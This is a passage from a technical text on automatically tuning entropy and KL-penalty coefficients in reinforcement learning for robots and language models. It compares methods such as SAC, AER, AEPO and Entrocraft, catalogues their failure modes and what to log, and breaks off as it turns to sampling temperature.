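In practice, Haarnoja and colleagues alternate single gradient steps on the policy and on α, instead of finding the best policy for each α. This doesn't guarantee convergence to the best solution, but it worked well in their tests. They store the logarithm of α so that α stays positive. The floor applies to the average entropy over all the states the robot visits, so the policy can act almost deterministically where one action is clearly best and more randomly elsewhere.

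They set H* to −1 nat for each dimension of the action, which comes to −6 for a simulated cheetah and −17 for a simulated humanoid. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative; for example, an action spread evenly over an interval of width 0.37 has an entropy of about −1.) On four simulated benchmarks with five random seeds each, this rule matched or beat SAC with a fixed temperature tuned separately for each task.

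A sensitivity test shows why the automatic adjustment rule is useful. The benchmarks all worked with reward scales between about 1 and 10, but a simulation of the four-legged robot needed a scale roughly a hundred times larger. The range of good target entropies was essentially the same for all the tasks. The real robot learned to walk in about two hours.

Language models have no equivalent of the "−1 per dimension" target, because token entropy can't be negative and a good target depends on the model and the prompts. Developers who adjust the coefficient automatically for text therefore need another way to choose the target.

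### A controller for the KL divergence

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought automatic adjustment to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained GPT-2 models with a KL penalty and found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence D* and adjusted β to reach it. Their controller measures the current divergence D and computes

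e = (D − D*)/D*, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2,

β ← β·(1 + 0.1·e).

If the divergence is twice its target, the relative error is 1, the limit reduces it to 0.2, and β grows by 2% per update. At that rate β doubles in 35 updates and grows tenfold in about 116. If the divergence is only 10% above its target, β grows by 1% per update. The limit prevents a single unusual batch from changing β by more than 2%, but it also slows the correction of a bad starting value. If the initial β is a thousand times too small, correcting it takes about 350 updates.

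The direction of the update follows from the argument used for entropy. Maximising reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ D* gives

L(π, β) = E[r] − β·(KL(π‖π_ref) − D*),

and the corresponding dual update raises β when the divergence is above D* and lowers it otherwise. Ziegler and colleagues' rule changes β by a percentage instead of a fixed amount, so β stays positive and the speed of adjustment doesn't depend on the reward scale.

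### Entropy floors when answers can be checked

The Skywork Open Reasoner 1 report (2025) applies an entropy floor to RLVR. Its rule measures the policy's average token entropy H_k at each training step k and keeps a stored coefficient c_k, which starts at zero:

c_(k+1) = c_k + Δ if H_k is below H*, and c_k − Δ if it is above

The code adds an entropy bonus of weight c_k to the loss only when H_k is at or below the target H*, which was set to 0.2 nats per token. This cutoff is the main difference from the SAC rule. With the full recipe, the 32-billion-parameter model's average on two mathematics competitions and a programming benchmark rose from 57.8% to 72.8%, but the recipe also included new data and several training stages, so the gain can't be attributed to the rule alone.

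An absolute target such as 0.2 nats can be demanding for one model and irrelevant to another. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, found that initial entropy varied greatly with the base model, the dataset and the sampling temperature. Their method, Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER), sets the target at 40% of the entropy H₀ measured in the first training step, and updates the coefficient by a fixed amount:

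H* = 0.4·H₀

c_(t+1) = max(0, c_t + 0.005·sign(H* − H_t))

The update uses only the sign of the error, so the coefficient c changes equally fast whether entropy is slightly or far below the target. Twenty consecutive steps below the target raise c from 0 to 0.1.

AER also gives harder prompts a larger bonus. If g is the share of correct responses in a prompt's group, the bonus for that prompt has weight

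c_t·max(0, 0.2 − g)/0.2.

With groups of eight responses, a prompt with no correct response gets the full weight c_t, a prompt with one gets 37.5% of it, and a prompt with two or more gets none. Zhang and colleagues based this weighting on the results of training Qwen3-4B-Base with several fixed coefficients. Moderately larger coefficients improved accuracy on competition problems but lowered it on the easier GSM8K problems, and a coefficient of 0.1 made accuracy drop suddenly on both.

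On a prompt with no correct response, only the bonus changes the policy. It can only make the next samples more varied, because the policy hasn't found a correct answer to favour. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to zero restricts the bonus to these prompts. In a test, this gave the highest average score, 55.8% compared with 55.4%.

AER raised Qwen3-8B-Base's chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts from 66.0% to 76.0%, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500. At 256 attempts on AIME 2025, it reached 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for the base model and 47.1% for GRPO. Clip-Cov, the best rival method, was much closer to AER, with 75.2% at 32 attempts and a single-attempt average only 0.4 points lower.

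The choice of target mattered less than the paper suggests in describing a clear optimum at 40% of the initial entropy. Average scores varied only between 54.2% and 55.4% for targets from 20% to 80%, and fell to 53.1% at 120%. A roughly chosen target may therefore be enough for developers.

### Controlling entropy through the training samples

Two other methods reach an entropy target without changing the weight of an entropy bonus. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Arbitrary Entropy Policy Optimization Breaks The Exploration Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, add extra training samples to GRPO. Their method, AEPO, has four steps:

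1. Measure the policy's average token entropy.
2. If it is below the target, draw extra responses at a sampling temperature of T = 1.2, and otherwise at T = 0.8.
3. Keep only the correct ones, about 60 per step when raising entropy and 30 when lowering it.
4. Train on these with REINFORCE, at a fixed weight, alongside the usual GRPO update on ordinary samples.

Training on the extra samples makes the policy flatter or sharper, depending on the temperature used to draw them. Suppose two tokens are both correct and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At T = 1.2, the samples contain them in proportions of 0.76 and 0.24, so imitating the samples makes the policy more even. At T = 0.8, the proportions are 0.85 and 0.15, so imitation makes it less even. Incorrect samples have a reward of zero, so the method never trains the policy to imitate the errors that a higher temperature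 produces.

AEPO's supporting theorem covers only one-token responses and assumes that each logit can change independently, so it is narrower than the word "arbitrary" in AEPO's name implies. It shows that if a REINFORCE step would lower entropy, sampling at a slightly higher temperature makes the drop smaller. The evidence that entropy stays near a chosen target comes from the experiments.

Wang and colleagues tested four entropy targets on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The averages over seven mathematics benchmarks were 53.0% at 0.25 nats, 53.9% at 0.5, 53.5% at 0.75 and 53.1% at 1.0, compared with 51.6% for GRPO. They interpret this as evidence of an optimal level of entropy, but the four averages are within a point of each other. The best target also differed between similar tests. The score on AIME 2024 was 37.9% at the lowest target and 33.2% at the highest, while the score on AIME 2025 rose from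 11.3% to 15.6%.

Two control runs make it unlikely that the gain came from extra data alone. In the first, which drew the extra samples at T = 1, entropy collapsed and the average fell to 51.3%. The second kept the temperature rule but used GRPO's advantages, which include negative values for wrong answers. Entropy collapsed again, and the average was 51.6%.

The AEPO paper also claims that the method lets a model solve problems the base model cannot. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, AEPO solved 83.3% and the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 80.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The two tied on AIME 2025, and with 128 attempts the base model still solved more problems on two other benchmarks. A fairer conclusion is that AEPO preserved most of the variety that GRPO lost.

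Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, control entropy by discarding samples. Their method, Entrocraft, compares average token entropy with a range. It drops every response with a positive advantage when entropy is below the range, drops every response with a negative advantage when entropy is above it, and keeps all responses otherwise.

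This works because, when a response's probability is above a certain threshold, rewarding it lowers entropy and penalising it raises entropy. Li and colleagues prove this without assuming independent logits. In their measurements on Qwen3-4B-Base, average probabilities were well above the threshold. Correct responses also had higher probabilities than incorrect ones, so rewarding them lowered entropy more than penalising incorrect ones raised it.

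Dropping responses leaves less data for raising entropy. If entropy is too low and seven of the eight responses to a prompt are correct, the update for that prompt uses only the wrong one. The amount of data shrinks further as the policy improves and wrong responses become rarer.

### Schedules for the target and for α

For this reason, Li and colleagues lower the target range during training. They compared three schedules in runs of up to about 400,000 training samples. With a constant target of 0.5 nats, entropy began to fluctuate sharply after about 200,000 samples and performance dropped. When the range fell from 0.6–0.7 nats to 0.1–0.2, training remained stable and scores kept improving. A linear decline did slightly better than a cosine-shaped one.

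At the end of the long run, Entrocraft scored 16.2% on AIME 2025 and 79.9% on MATH-500. GRPO scored 9.4% and 76.6%, and Clip-Cov scored 15.0% and 77.5%. The declining target is therefore useful, but Clip-Cov got most of the AIME gain over GRPO without a target.

A developer can also schedule α directly, for example by lowering it in equal steps from 2 to 0.5. If training ends at the optimum, the final policy is the same as with a constant α of 0.5. The schedule can help only by changing which responses the policy tries during training.

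Scheduling α gives less control than scheduling the entropy target, because the entropy at a given α depends on the rewards. Even when α is constant, entropy can fall as if α were being lowered. In a SAC run with a fixed temperature, Haarnoja and colleagues saw entropy fall slowly as the robot's expected rewards grew. The automatic rule held entropy near its target in the same task.

### Comparison with a fixed entropy bonus

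The AER, AEPO and Entrocraft papers each compare their method with GRPO and with GRPO plus an ordinary entropy bonus. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy. The rows use different benchmarks, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Model | GRPO | With ordinary bonus | With the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AER | Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.0% | 48.8% | 55.4% |
| AEPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.6% | 51.1% | 53.9% |
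| Entrocraft | Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.2% | 47.0% | 53.5% |

All three did better than the ordinary bonus, but the comparisons are less decisive than they look. AEPO's baseline used a single coefficient, 0.015, and *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* had already reported an entropy explosion at 0.005 on the same model. Zhang and colleagues describe their fixed coefficient as tuned but don't give its value. They also chose each method's checkpoint by its score on AIME 2025, one of the four benchmarks in the average.

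Entrocraft's average depends on an AIME 2025 score that appears as 15.1% in one table and 16.5% in another. The lower figure would make the average 53.0%. The gain over GRPO was smaller for larger models, at 1.9 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.2 points for Qwen3-14B-Base.

AER's component tests come closest to testing automatic adjustment directly. Weighting the bonus by difficulty, without the entropy target, raised the average from 48.8% to 53.7%. The version Zhang and colleagues label as adaptive adjustment alone reached 53.5%. However, its four scores are identical to those in another table for a difficulty threshold of 1, a setting that still gives harder prompts a larger bonus. If the two entries are the same run, none of the tests combines an automatic coefficient with an equal bonus for every prompt. Much of AER's advantage may then come from giving harder prompts a larger bonus, which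 a developer could do with a fixed coefficient.

### Choosing what to constrain

A developer can put the limit on entropy, on divergence or on reward. The last option turns the problem around by maximising entropy as long as quality stays high enough. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose it in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*:

maximise H(π) subject to E[r] ≥ R,

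where R is the lowest acceptable average reward. With a multiplier λ, the expression to maximise is H(π) + λ·(E[r] − R), and its optimum is proportional to exp(λr). This is the Boltzmann policy with α = 1/λ.

| Limit | Quantity to maximise | Update to the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of at least H* | Reward | Raise α when entropy is below H* |
| KL divergence of at most D* | Reward | Raise β when divergence is above D* |
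| Reward of at least R | Entropy | Lower α when reward is below R |

An entropy floor and a quality floor lead to the same set of policies. For the three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, an entropy floor of 0.83 nats and a quality floor of 1.58 both give the policy at α = 1. The choice matters when the rewards or prompts change, because an entropy floor then lets quality vary to maintain variety, and a quality floor does the reverse.

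The main argument for an entropy floor is that it targets entropy collapse directly. Entropy also takes little compute to measure, and the floor needs no reference model. But the floor doesn't distinguish useful variety from noise. In the earlier case of a 50-token response that earns 10 while every other string earns 0, the best policy with an average of 0.2 nats per token writes the good response about 98% of the time and random tokens the other 2%.

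A KL ceiling does guard against noise, and it also implies an entropy floor. Rearranging the definition of the divergence gives

H(π) ≥ E_π[−log π_ref(y)] − D*.

If the policy's responses have an average surprisal of 100 nats under the reference model and the KL divergence from that model is capped at 10 nats, the policy's entropy is at least 90 nats. The policy can lower this minimum by producing text that is more probable under the reference model.

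A ceiling on the divergence suits training against a learned reward model especially well, because Gao and colleagues' results make divergence the sensible quantity to control. If a reliable checker provides the reward instead, a tight ceiling could stop the policy from learning solutions that the reference model rarely produces.

A quality floor is attractive for open-ended writing, where the developer may know how good a response must be but not how many different good responses exist. However, the floor constrains only the average score, so some responses can still be bad. In the 50-token example, a floor of 9 lets the policy write noise 10% of the time, and maximising entropy makes it do so. If the score comes from a learned reward model, the policy can also meet the floor with responses that the model scores too highly.

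Pan and colleagues address the noise problem with a second version that adds a KL ceiling. With multipliers λ₁ on quality and λ₂ on divergence, its optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(λ₂/(λ₂+1))·exp(λ₁·r(y)/(λ₂+1)).

This is the general optimum with α = (1 + λ₂)/λ₁ and β = λ₂/λ₁, so α is always larger than β. The offline loss is therefore the same as Soft Preference Learning's, although the paper presents its objective as distinct. The paper's settings correspond to α = 0.014 and β = 0.01. The version without a ceiling has the reference-free loss that Çağatan and Akgün also derived, with α = 0.004.

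Pan and colleagues set the multipliers by hand and kept them fixed, so their experiments test a fixed entropy weight rather than a quality floor. The results are encouraging. The researchers trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared them with a standard KL-penalised baseline. The version without a ceiling had more varied output on all four and slightly higher quality scores on MT-Bench. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 39.2 against 38.0 for diversity and 7.84 against 7.80 for quality. Adding the ceiling raised that model's diversity further, to 39.7, but lowered its quality to 7.31.

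In their online runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems, and at first entropy rose too far and reward fell sharply. A true quality floor would have raised λ, which lowers the weight on entropy. They instead removed the entropy-raising term for incorrect responses, which made training much more stable. Single-attempt accuracy was then about the same as the baseline's, and accuracy over many attempts was higher, especially on harder problems.

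This remedy is nearly the opposite of AER's rule, which gives the largest bonus to prompts that the policy always gets wrong. Both can work, probably because AER reduces its coefficient whenever average entropy exceeds the target, which keeps the bonus on failed prompts from growing unchecked. A fixed λ keeps pushing entropy up even after the responses have become worse, so it is safer to apply it only where the answers are right.

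## How automatic adjustment fails and how to detect it

Rules that adjust α automatically can fail in several ways. Researchers have seen some of these failures in language models and others only in games or robot control. A few follow from the equations but have not been reported in practice.

### Overshoot and oscillation

An entropy bonus takes many updates to change a policy, so a rule that keeps raising α while entropy is low can push α past the safe range before entropy responds. For example, if a rule raises α by 2% at every step on which entropy is below its target, α can go from 0.001 to above 0.005 in 82 steps. In the fixed-coefficient runs of *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, entropy exploded at 0.005 but not at 0.001.

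In a simple model, adjusting α in smaller steps doesn't stop entropy from overshooting its target. Let α_b be the coefficient at which the bonus balances the reward's tendency to lower entropy. Suppose each training step changes entropy H by k·(α − α_b), and the rule changes α by η·(H* − H), where H* is the target. α rises as long as entropy is below the target, so α is at its highest when entropy reaches the target, and entropy keeps rising past it. With k = 2 and η = 0.0005, a run that starts at α_b with entropy 0.2 nats below the target reaches 0.2 nats above it about 100 steps later, then swings back. A smaller η slows these swings but doesn't reduce their size.

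Language models show this delay. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* applied the Skywork rule to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the target set at the model's initial entropy. Entropy fell sharply at first, then rose and fluctuated around the target. The oscillation did little visible harm, as accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and overtook that of the run without the rule. The idea that the rule itself can cause an entropy explosion is an inference from runs with fixed coefficients.

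AER's rule could raise its coefficient too far, because the coefficient has no upper limit and can reach 0.1 within 20 steps. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the coefficient at 0.1, accuracy dropped and responses became much longer. Their adaptive runs stayed stable, perhaps because AER weights the coefficient by difficulty, so most prompts receive only part of it.

The simplest protection is a cap on the coefficient. In one set-up, AEnt, the method in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, keeps its coefficient between 0.0006 and 0.009. Each step changes the coefficient by 0.002 times the distance between entropy and a band of 0.15–0.24 nats. Even at zero entropy, the coefficient rises by only 0.0003 per step, so it takes 24 steps to get from its starting value of 0.002 to the cap. If entropy jumped to 2 nats, the coefficient would fall from the cap to its lower limit in three steps.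 The faster fall is useful because an entropy explosion needs a faster response than a slow decline.

When a constant coefficient replaced AEnt's automatic adjustment, entropy rose sharply partway through training, and the responses grew longer because they repeated the same reasoning. Test scores were similar with and without the adjustment, so a developer who watched only the scores would have missed the failure.

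A more thorough remedy comes from control engineering, where the usual rule is called integral control because the coefficient is a running sum of past errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that such updates can oscillate when they enforce a safety limit on a simulated robot. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds a term proportional to the current error, which damps the oscillation, and a term for the error's rate of change, which lets the coefficient respond before the limit is reached.

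In the simple model, adding 0.032·(H* − H) to the coefficient α cuts the overshoot from 0.2 nats to about 0.03. But the added term immediately raises α by about 0.006, twice the largest rise under the original rule, so the cap is still necessary.

*EntroPIC* (2025) uses proportional and integral terms to control entropy in language models. Its controller adjusts the weights on positive and negative advantages in the update, rather than an entropy bonus. The integral term removes the constant error that a proportional term alone leaves when something else pushes entropy steadily in one direction. For example, if entropy drifts down by 0.002 nats per step and a proportional-only controller adds back 0.04 nats per step for each nat of error, entropy settles 0.05 nats below the target.

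### Accumulated error

A running sum can also grow too large while the rule has no effect. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes this in control tasks, where the sum grows rapidly if the limit is tight and the initial policy is far outside it. The paper replaces the sum with a moving average. After 100 steps with an error of 1, the sum is 100, but the average can't exceed 1. But the average shrinks to zero along with the error, so this term can keep a coefficient above zero only if some error remains.

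The Skywork rule, as published, can fail in a worse way, by lowering entropy when it should raise it. Its stored coefficient has no lower limit, so 100 steps with entropy above the target take it from zero to −100Δ, where Δ is the fixed change per step. If entropy then drops below the target, the rule applies this negative coefficient, which pushes entropy down further, and the coefficient needs another 100 steps to return to zero. This follows from the formula, and code that keeps the stored coefficient from going below zero avoids it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that a fixed coefficient of −0.001 made entropy collapse more severe.

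### A target that no good policy can meet

A wrong entropy target will ruin a policy even if the adjustment rule doesn't oscillate. *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings* (Christodoulou, 2019) adapted SAC to discrete actions and set the target at 0.98·log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. This target became a common default.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the formula gives a target of about 10.6 nats per token, the entropy of an even choice among about 40,000 tokens. If a policy at this target spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong tokens, it gives the right token a probability of only about 3%. Language models normally have far lower entropy. Omura and colleagues' Mistral models averaged 1.0 to 1.3 nats per token, and Skywork used a target of 0.2. AEnt, which measured entropy over only the more probable tokens, used target bands of 0.15–0.24 and 0.35–0.62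 nats. A rule with a target of 10.6 nats would therefore keep raising α until the text became noise. This is an inference from the formula, but experiments on games support it.

With nine possible actions, a policy that meets the 98% target can choose its most likely action only about 21% of the time if it chooses the others equally often. Christodoulou's untuned algorithm still beat a tuned version of Rainbow in 10 of 20 Atari games after 100,000 steps. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the target performs badly in most environments because no good policy is that random.

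Xu and colleagues also found that a target can be too low. In the game MsPacman, which has nine actions, a target of 1% of the maximum is 0.022 nats, but the policy's entropy levelled off at about 0.1. They attribute this to actions with nearly identical effects, since preferring one over another barely changes the return. Entropy stayed above the target, so α fell exponentially towards zero and the entropy bonus disappeared. They argue that the policy then settles early on the actions with the highest estimated values, while those estimates are still poor, and that this is hard to unlearn.

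Their solution starts the target at its maximum, log|A|, and lowers it in stages. The algorithm tracks a moving average and standard deviation of the policy's entropy. When the average is close to the target and the standard deviation is small, it multiplies the target by a constant factor below one. This schedule did better than constant targets of 98%, 50% and 1% of the maximum in eight of 24 environments, and no single constant target did best in as many. The success is modest, since at least one constant target did as well or better in the other 16.

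Waiting for entropy to settle before lowering the target seems important. In MsPacman, Xu and colleagues also tried lowering the target at fixed times, from 98% to 1% of the maximum over a million steps. This schedule did much worse, and α became extremely high early in training. Li and colleagues' declining target for language models lowers entropy in a similar way, but starts from a realistic level.

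For text, it is better to base the entropy target on the model's own measured entropy than on any formula that uses vocabulary size. AER's target of 40% of initial entropy also worked, without retuning, on a second mathematics dataset and another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues report that, on both models, AER improved faster early in training and its scores stayed above those of Clip-Higher.

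### A moving objective

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a second network that predicts the total future reward from each state or action. In SAC, the critic's prediction includes the future entropy bonus, multiplied by α. Every change in α therefore makes the critic's existing predictions wrong.

Suppose a robot's policy has an entropy of 1 nat at every step, and each step further into the future counts for 1% less. Future entropy then contributes 99α to the critic's prediction. Halving α from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the correct prediction by 9.9, even though the robot's behaviour and rewards haven't changed.

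A sudden change in α does the most damage when the algorithm computes its policy directly from the critic. If two actions' values differ by 0.1, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the odds between them from about 3:1 to about 22,000:1 without further training. Soft Q-learning is an algorithm of this kind. When Xu and colleagues lowered its entropy target in the game Seaquest, α dropped abruptly and the reward fell to zero. SAC is more stable because its separate policy network takes time to adjust to the new α.

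Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, propose a more direct solution for robot control. They train one critic to predict reward, Q_r, and another to predict future entropy, Q_e. Neither prediction contains α. The policy update combines them by maximising

Q_r + α·(−log π + Q_e),

so a new α takes effect immediately and leaves both critics' targets unchanged.

They make a second criticism, that the usual rule is short-sighted because it looks only at the entropy of single steps. Their rule adjusts α until the discounted entropy over a whole trajectory equals a budget,

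H_budget = ρ·H₀/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, H₀ is SAC's usual target of −1 nat per action dimension and ρ scales it. Since H₀ is negative, a larger ρ means a less random policy.

The usual constraint on single-step entropy is closer to the constraint on trajectory entropy than Zhan and colleagues suggest. The minimum that Haarnoja and colleagues derived applies to the average entropy over states, although Zhan and colleagues write that the usual rule demands the same randomness in every state. If the training states follow the policy's own long-run distribution, the average trajectory entropy is the average single-step entropy divided by 1 − γ, so the two constraints are equivalent. They can differ in practice because many training states come from older policies and because episodes end.

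Zhan and colleagues added both changes to DSAC-T, an improved version of SAC, and called the result DSAC-E. They tested it on eight simulated control tasks with five random seeds. It matched or beat all seven competing algorithms, with gains over the runner-up of 16% on a humanoid, 22% on a four-legged robot and 21% on a two-legged walker. On the humanoid, they also removed the changes one at a time:

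| Version | Average return on the humanoid |
|---|---|
| DSAC-E | 12,542 ± 280 |
| Without the trajectory constraint | 11,786 ± 374 |
| Also without separate critics | 11,455 ± 404 |
| Original DSAC-T (ρ = 1 instead of 20) | 10,829 ± 243 |

Separating the critics, the part that addresses the moving objective, added 331 points, less than the standard deviation of either run. Changing the entropy target from ρ = 1 to ρ = 20 added 626 points. These results suggest that the moving objective, though a real flaw in the algorithm, hurts performance less than a poorly chosen target.

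The theoretical argument doesn't strengthen the case much. It shows that a smaller entropy budget raises the upper limit on the reward a policy can earn, but a higher limit doesn't guarantee that the policy will earn more.

Zhan and colleagues leave language models to future work. The failure can't occur in this form in GRPO or RLOO, which have no critic. It could occur in PPO when the code adds the entropy or KL term to the reward, because the critic then has to relearn its predictions whenever the coefficient changes. Changing the coefficient also makes the shaped reward a misleading measure of progress. If responses have 300 nats of entropy, raising α from 0.001 to 0.002 adds 0.3 to the average shaped reward even if the text doesn't improve, so developers should plot the raw reward separately.

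### Entropy that stays above the target

The usual rules keep α at zero or above, so they can raise entropy but can't lower it. This is correct when the target is a minimum, because a policy already above it needs no entropy bonus. The rules fall short if the developer also expects them to bring entropy down to the target.

When entropy is too high, AER removes its own bonus, and ordinary GRPO updates then usually bring entropy down. But other parts of a recipe can raise entropy without any bonus. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that Clip-Higher alone raised entropy during training, and that taking more gradient steps on each batch made it rise faster. In such a run, a one-sided rule like AER's has no further effect once it has lowered α to zero, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that AER prevents both collapse and explosion may not hold. AEnt's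 rule is weaker still against rising entropy, because it keeps α above zero and so never removes the bonus completely.

This failure combines two observations in language models, an adjustment rule that stops lowering α at zero and entropy that rises even without an entropy bonus. Neither paper reports both in the same run. The failure is easy to detect because α stays at its lower limit while entropy keeps rising.

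The best correction is usually to remove the cause, for example by returning Clip-Higher's upper limit from 1.28 to 1.2. Allowing α to become negative would also lower entropy, but in the run with a coefficient of −0.001, the model became more overconfident than under ordinary GRPO, and its probabilities distinguished less well between right and wrong answers. A developer who tries a negative α should limit it tightly and return it to zero once entropy reaches the target.

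### Reward normalisation as a hidden temperature

A run with a constant α can still have a changing temperature. GRPO divides each advantage by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, and many implementations, including AER's, add the entropy bonus separately. Treating σ as a fixed number, the update for one prompt follows

(1/σ)·∇E[r] + α·∇H = (1/σ)·∇(E[r] + α·σ·H).

The factor outside the brackets changes only the size of the step. The effective temperature for that prompt is therefore α·σ.

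If a checker gives rewards of 1 and 0 and the policy is right with probability p, the standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.50 when p is 0.5 and 0.22 when p is 0.95. As the policy improves from 0.5 to 0.95, the effective temperature falls by more than half, although the logged α hasn't changed. Easy and hard prompts in the same batch also have different effective temperatures.

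This calculation assumes large groups. In a group of eight responses at a pass rate of 0.95, all eight are right about 66% of the time, which leaves only the bonus to change the policy. Averaging the update over all possible groups gives an effective temperature of

α·p(1 − p)/E[σ_g],

where σ_g is the standard deviation within a sampled group.

| Pass rate | Very large groups | Groups of eight |
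|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50α | 0.54α |
| 0.95 | 0.22α | 0.40α |
| 0.99 | 0.10α | 0.38α |

For groups of eight, the effective temperature never falls below α/√7 (about 0.38α), so the hidden change is much smaller than the simple formula implies.

Since σ depends on the policy, dividing by it changes the objective as well as the learning speed. For very large groups and rewards of 1 and 0, the update maximises 2·arcsin(√p) + α·H for each prompt, instead of p + α·H. An automatic rule can raise α to compensate for the average change, but it can't equalise the temperature between prompts. These effects follow from the algebra, and the experiments described here don't isolate them. Developers can avoid them by dividing all rewards by one constant chosen before training.

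### Averages that conceal noise

Mean token entropy can be exactly on target while the text is bad. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a target of 0.2 nats per token amounts to 200 nats in total. A good policy might have 1 nat at each of 200 positions, choosing between reasonable continuations. A policy that picks uniformly from 50,000 tokens at 19 positions, and is deterministic everywhere else, has almost the same average. Its responses contain 19 random tokens, but the rule makes almost no change to α because the average is so close to the target.

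Long responses can distort the average entropy too. Suppose seven responses of 500 tokens each have an entropy of 0.05 nats per token, and one rambling response of 7,000 tokens has 0.35. The average over all tokens is 0.25 nats, which looks healthy even though seven of the eight responses come from a nearly collapsed distribution.

These examples are hypothetical, but experiments on language models show that average entropy is a poor measure of quality, so reaching an entropy target is little evidence that a model performs well. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* calculated rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy during training on mathematics. (A rank correlation is 1 when two quantities always rise together and −1 when one always falls as the other rises.) The correlation was 0.42 on AIME 2024, 0.05 on AIME 2025 and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench,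 a programming test. Entropy and accuracy both change during a run, so these figures don't show that one causes the other.

### What to log

Taricco recommends reporting how entropy varies with token position, along with response length, KL divergence from the reference model, accuracy over one attempt and over many, and calibration. Each can reveal something the others miss. For example, single-attempt accuracy can stay high while the policy's outputs become less varied, and an overconfident model can seem competent if nobody measures calibration.

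KL is worth measuring even when the objective has no KL penalty. Measuring held-out quality requires an independent judge or checker, because a learned reward can keep rising during overoptimisation, sometimes along with entropy. The highest 1% of per-position entropy values are more informative than another average.

If entropy oscillates and the cause is unclear, the developer can restart from a checkpoint with α frozen at its recent average. If the oscillation stops, the adjustment rule was probably responsible. If it continues, the clipping limits, the data or the number of gradient steps per batch are more likely causes. Changing several at once would make it hard to tell which change helped.

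The table gives the expected pattern for each failure. Some entries are predictions from the mechanism, particularly those for KL.

| Failure | α | Entropy by position | Length and KL | Held-out quality | First correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | Keeps rising until entropy passes the target | Swings above and below the target | Both rise at entropy peaks | Flat, or dips at the peaks | Cap α, then add a proportional term |
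| Accumulated error | Stays negative or very high long after entropy crosses the target | Returns to the target late | KL keeps growing during the delay | Stalls or falls | Limit the stored coefficient at both ends |
| Target too high | Climbs without levelling off | Rises at nearly every position | Both grow | Falls | Set the target at about 40% of initial entropy |
| Target too low | Decays towards zero | Falls early at nearly every position | Length may change little | Many-attempt accuracy stalls or falls | Raise the target, or lower it in stages |
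| Moving objective, with a critic | Changes abruptly | Jumps soon afterwards | KL jumps too | Drops after each change, as critic error rises | Change α more slowly, then try separate critics |
| One-sided rule | Stays at its lower limit | Keeps rising | Both grow | Levels off or falls | Restore the standard upper clipping limit |
| Hidden temperature | Constant, or rises to compensate | Falls most on prompts the policy usually gets right | No distinctive pattern | Many-attempt accuracy falls on easier prompts | Divide all rewards by one constant |
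| Misleading average | Steady | Near the maximum at a few positions and near zero elsewhere | A few very long responses, with high KL at the noisy positions | Falls although mean entropy is on target | Leave unlikely tokens out of the entropy calculation |

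## Changing the sampling temperature instead

When a policy's responses become too similar, during or after training, developers often raise the sampling temperature T instead of α. A new T takes effect at the next token. But T can't replace α, because it acts on one token at a time and doesn't depend on the reward.

### Tempering tokens and tempering responses

Sampling at temperature T raises every next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results at each position to sum to 1. This generally gives a different distribution over complete responses than raising each complete response's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling those.

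Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely continuations follow A, and only one follows B. Each response starting with A then has a probability of 0.06, so the response starting with B is the most probable, although A is the more probable first token.

| | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 60% | 40% |
| T = 0.5, token by token | 69% | 31% |
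| T = 0.5, whole responses | 18% | 82% |
| T = 2, token by token | 55% | 45% |
| T = 2, whole responses | 79% | 21% |

At both temperatures the two methods move A in opposite directions. To temper whole responses one token at a time, a sampler would have to multiply each p(a)^(1/T) by

S(a) = Σ_c p(c | a)^(1/T),

where c runs over the possible continuations. At T = 0.5, S is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, after A and 1 after B. The weights are therefore 0.036 and 0.16, which gives B its 82%. For real text the sum has far too many terms to compute at every step, so ordinary sampling leaves it out.

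Soft Preference Learning applies a temperature to whole responses. Its optimal policy is DPO's with each response's probability raised to the power β/α, which corresponds to a temperature of α/β.

The same T also applies at every position. For example, a policy might split two equally good tokens 94% to 6% at one position and give a wrong token 1% at another. Raising T to 2 evens the first split to 80% and 20%, but also raises the wrong token to 9%. A pure maximum-entropy policy with α = 0.22 and a reward of 1 for a right token would split the good tokens evenly and still give the wrong one about 1%.

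### Training on samples from a different temperature

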